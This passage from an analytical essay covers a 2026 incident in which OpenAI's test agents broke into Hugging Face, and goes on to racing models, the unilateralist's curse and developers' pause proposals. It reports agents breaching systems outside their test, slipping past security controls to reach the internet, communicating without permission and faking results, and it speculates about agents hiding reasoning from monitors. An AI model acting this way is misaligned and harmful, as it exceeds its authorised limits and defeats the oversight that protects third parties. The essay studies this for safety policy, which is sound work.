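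Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they could not determine why the company missed the earlier signs. For May and June, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes.

### A recoverable error, and what it taught

As far as the public reports show, the harm to Hugging Face was mostly recoverable. A company can replace stolen credentials and rebuild its servers, although it can't be sure of recovering every copy of its private data. OpenAI traced the causes and changed its practices. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tool use by a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the most severe alerts, staff should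 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A defender of iterative deployment can reasonably call this a painful error that made later systems safer.

But the incident met only some of the conditions for learning from errors. The failure was not contained, since it reached a company that had not agreed to take part in the test. Outsiders noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The damage seems to have been limited largely by the agents' goal of passing a test, not by OpenAI's controls. Equally capable agents with a more destructive goal might have done far more harm in the six days between the last break-in and OpenAI's first alarm.

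OpenAI also failed to apply the lessons across its own work. By 20 July it had been using the new monitor on its long-running model for several weeks, but it had not applied its monitoring to the cyber tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation. The company had learned that persistent models look for ways around barriers, but it still ran a large number of them behind barriers without close supervision.

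OpenAI can fairly say that its public products were safer than its laboratory. In a later test, it found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some of those safeguards came from years of watching customers use its systems, which supports the second premise. But withholding a model is not enough to prevent harm, since most of the attack on Hugging Face came from a research model that no customer had ever used.

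Longer testing in place of early release has the same problem. Developers cannot learn how dangerous a model is without testing it, and testing its most dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In the option-value example, a small trial was worthwhile only if the possible loss shrank with the size of the trial. OpenAI ran its cyber tests as if this condition held, but by July the agents' behaviour had shown that it might not.

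OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". Sterri and Skjelbred expected companies to explain such accidents away as technical faults, but OpenAI did so only in part. It blamed gaps in its safeguards but also conceded that the models had acted against the aims of their tasks and that real loss of control was now possible. METR has also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

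One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning that "might be the last one we get". If later systems become better at hiding what they do, developers will see fewer small failures, even if the danger is growing. OpenAI learned a good deal from this incident because the agents wrote down their reasoning and left thousands of messages, but it cannot count on later agents to do the same.

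### Safety cases before training

In August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence about how its models behave. In September 2026 it proposed that frontier training runs should continue only after a safety case has been made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

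The proposal concedes that deployment is too late to start being careful. In 2023 OpenAI described testing systems rigorously after training and before release. This approach assumes that training and testing are themselves fairly safe. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had learned during training to communicate without permission, and it did its damage during a test. A developer that needs a safety case to continue a training run has to justify the run before it can learn from the finished system.

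The proposal also shifts the burden of proof that worried Brundage. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the tests continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop them, whereas under a rule that requires a safety case, they would have had to justify continuing.

OpenAI still holds the other premises. Nobody can test a system that does not yet exist, so a safety case for a large training run has to rely on smaller or earlier models, and it is sound only if findings from those models apply to the larger one. If the larger system differs from them as much as the persistent models of 2026 differed from their predecessors, the safety case may fail where people most need it. A reviewer who understood this could ask for a wider margin of safety or refuse the run. But if the company that wants the run also judges its own safety case, the decision stays with the organisation that chose to continue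 in June.

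## The argument from competition

A developer that doubts its own safety case can call off the training run. Developers often reply that this would achieve little, because their rivals would carry on. They argue that a company that pauses alone gives up ground to competitors who care less about safety, and that it is better to have a cautious company at the front of the field than a reckless one. They also argue that one more release adds little risk once similar systems are available. These arguments depend on what rivals would actually do, so whether they hold can change from year to year.

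### How developers have used it

The argument for a cautious leader predates most of the companies that now rely on it. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email, later disclosed in their lawsuit, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the founders believed a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, in contrast to Google's for-profit laboratory.

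Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on a similar theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone. It can publish safety methods for others to copy and attract talented people whom its rivals then have to win back. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that it works better for a company at the front, and that being in front "also accelerates the field".

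Some evidence supports the theory. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But people who wanted a more careful alternative to Google have also created two powerful competitors to it in little more than a decade.

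Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some commitments still apply when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same. The July 2026 version repeats this reasoning.

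Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is apt because Odysseus had his sailors tie him up knowing that he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing unattractive, which is also when a company will most want to drop it. Still, keeping such a promise could do harm if it left the field to worse developers. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

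OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has had a narrower clause since April 2025. If a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they still tie its standard to that company's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still have stronger safeguards than the rival, and it could judge the added risk small because the rival has already made the world more dangerous.

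### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much precaution to take, s, between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

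Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and one is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by cutting its precaution to just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's precaution. That is worth doing if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is what the follower expects from losing. The leader therefore takes as much precaution as it can without tempting the follower to overtake:

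s = Δ / e

If Δ is larger than e, the leader can afford full precaution. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the leader's advantage is 0.1 and the teams' enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80 percent, although both teams would be better off if both took full precautions. The teams have the same values, and neither is reckless by nature. The leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is and how much the teams mind losing to each other.

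Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind gains little by reducing its precautions, but two teams that know they are level will abandon theirs entirely.

The model gives reason for pessimism about the present situation. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which means small leads, and his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies high enmity. But the model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that the first team to finish takes everything. If customers and recruits reward safety, as Amodei claims, the benefits of some precautions make up for the delay. This is less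 true of precautions that consist of waiting, which are the ones developers argued about in 2026.

Whether a careful company should join a race depends on how its entry affects the other developers. Suppose that if it stays out, reckless developers would build superintelligence with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning, and its own risk would be 10 percent if it won. But its entry makes the others hurry, which raises their risk to 28 percent. The overall risk is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 28, or 19 percent, so joining helps slightly. If the others' risk rose above 30 percent, joining would make things worse. Nobody has measured this effect for Anthropic or OpenAI.

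The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic has made a poor trade. He argues that by racing it draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and he considers its safety standard "woefully inadequate". According to an article in Lawfare, when nations compete, racing ahead often speeds competitors up, because developers quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's advances. If that is right, a leader that pauses also slows the companies that copy it, and loses less of its lead than the argument from competition assumes.

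### When one mistaken developer is enough

Competition also creates a problem even when all the developers mean well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) called it the unilateralist's curse. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one of them is too optimistic.

Suppose five developers have built the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance would be 65 percent. If the five released the system only when a majority judged it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would be less than 1 percent.

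These figures assume that the developers err independently. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay at 10 percent. Real developers are probably between these two cases, since they share many methods but know different things about their own systems.

Bostrom and his colleagues concluded that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that its system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its judgment is right nine times out of ten. If it then judges the system safe, it should be 90 percent confident that it is. But if it learns that four equally reliable rivals have independently judged the same system dangerous, the chance that it is safe falls to about 0.1 percent. Following this advice can also lead a developer who correctly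 judges a system safe to hold back when most of the others are wrong.

The argument from competition leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose one of the five developers correctly judges the system dangerous but expects another to release it by mistake. The chance that at least one of the other four will do so is 34 percent. If the developer releases its own system for that reason, it raises the chance of a release to 100 percent.

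### "If I don't, someone else will"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist who opposes chemical and biological weapons is offered a job developing them. If she refuses, someone else will do the work, so her refusal seems to achieve nothing. Glover contrasts this reasoning with a principle from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that a lie may come into the world, but not through him.

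Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he did not think avoiding personal involvement in harm was enough by itself to justify a refusal. But he thought people should look closely at the claim that an act makes no difference. A refusal may encourage colleagues to refuse too, and whoever replaces the person who refuses may be slower or less able.

Developers can also rarely be certain that someone else will act. Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous one if the developer doesn't. Holding back then lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction means 80 million fewer expected deaths. Even if the rival is certain to release its system six months later, holding back gives people six more months to prepare.

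Glover's best-known example concerns small contributions. A hundred armed bandits arrive in a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bowl. Some of the bandits feel bad, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, because no villager can notice the loss of a single bean. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even when that share is too small to perceive.

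Judging a technology by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, can mislead in the same way when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The comparison is often reasonable, because withholding a chatbot protects nobody if it only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) criticized many studies of misuse for never making this comparison.

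Suppose five developers each release four models a year. Each developer allows a release to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with what is already available, and every release adds that much. All twenty releases pass, and by December the chance has risen by 2 points. If the developers had instead measured every release against the risk in January, with a shared limit of 0.5 points, the sixth release would have failed.

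If two developers are each about to release an equally dangerous system, each can argue that its own release adds no danger because the other's system will be available anyway. Both may be right, yet there would be no danger if both held back. Only an agreement between them, or a rule that covers both, addresses the harm they cause together.

### The change of position in 2026

During 2026, the developers increasingly asked for such rules. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that voluntary commitments and transparency were no longer enough for some risks. He asked for mandatory testing and for government powers to restrict dangerous deployments, according to Business Standard. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

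On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Fist and Khan note in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported it.

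On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over much of the internet.

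Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to using outside evaluators. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. This is partly because competition law restricts agreements among rivals, including some that would prevent a race.

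Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He thought the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about when safety research is most productive, and Bostrom uses a similar idea in his scenarios for a late pause. But a pause in 2023 could also have given governments time to write rules before the companies had so much at stake.

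Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reports that Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was "right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had accepted the whole plan.

Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Both decisions set OpenAI back, and it made them without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

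### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purposes are better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and no incident is said to have prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

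Amodei wants that limit to be part of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and controls on the general pace of development. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the limit on self-improvement, which a qualified agency could extend. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

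Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with the right goals could slip out of human control if nobody could understand its decisions.

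They suggest setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI will publish its own figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. In the race model, news about rivals' capabilities increases the danger, because a company that knows it is level with a rival has more reason to cut corners. Publishing the figures is therefore more likely to help if outsiders can also check each company's precautions.

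The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. OpenAI would rely on developers to agree on standards among themselves, while Amodei wants public agencies or licensed inspectors to be able to block training and deployment, as Diario TI explains. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture some gains from step-by-step reasoning.

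OpenAI also made a promise that conflicts with the argument from competition. It said it would give up superintelligence if building it meant that people lost control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same, according to NDTV Profit (2026). A company that keeps this promise would have to hold back even if it expected a rival to go ahead, much as Solzhenitsyn's principle requires. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a system would make people lose that control.

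Anthropic's delay can be reconciled with its February policy, in which the company refused to promise in advance that it would pause alone but did not rule it out. The autumn's events also provide some evidence of how such pauses affect a company's competitive position. OpenAI called the competitive disadvantage from its September pause "real", and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yet OpenAI and Anthropic remained among the leading developers. A delay of a few weeks evidently doesn't stop a careful company from competing, although a delay of two years might.

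### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think the companies are asking for rules that would benefit them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that if only the largest laboratories could afford to follow the rules, they would be able to write them and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

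The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* focuses on the timing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or will see the new one. According to the post, Anthropic's share prospectus had already mentioned in October that a delay of more than a month was a risk to investors. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

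The companies' motives are hard to judge from their support for regulation. A sincere developer afraid of losing ground would ask for rules that bind everyone, and so would an established company hoping to burden smaller competitors. Sacrifices that outsiders can verify are better evidence. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which embedded evaluators could confirm. A rule that a company wants for selfish reasons may still make people safer, and legislators can write it to spare small firms.

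### Governments that reject slowing down

The American government has so far refused to slow AI development. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, AP reported. That month he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, but did not limit the pace of development in either country.

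Political opponents of AI regulation apply the argument from competition to countries instead of companies. When Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI, supporters ran advertisements saying "we can't let China get the upper hand", Lawfare reports. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the race model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions, but hostility cancels some of that benefit, and chip restrictions could well increase both the lead and the hostility.

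Existing laws do not limit the speed of AI development, including how quickly models can improve themselves. Business Standard notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, and that California and New York have their own reporting rules. Calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where Lotz expects the balance of power to shift soon.

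### Whether the measures are too weak

Other critics accept that the developers are sincere but think they have proposed too little. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, describes OpenAI's two principles in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint has some force, because a limit that rises with developers' confidence will restrain them only if someone else judges whether that confidence is justified.

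*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that proposed monthly risk limits. The group's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because other research would continue. Lifland thinks that last figure is slightly too low, and he says the forecasts for the 60-to-90-day wait are highly uncertain.

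Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He was comparing it with the few months that separate American companies, while Lifland was asking when dangerous systems would arrive. A delay can therefore set a company back substantially against its competitors and still give society very little extra time before those systems arrive.

Lifland also doubts Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

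Even Lifland does not think America should stay paused regardless of what China does. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, and try to slow China down by other means. He accepts that a rival's behaviour can be a reason to proceed, but only after a serious attempt to change that behaviour. By that standard, a developer or government that has never offered its rivals a verifiable agreement is not yet entitled to claim that those rivals would go ahead anyway.
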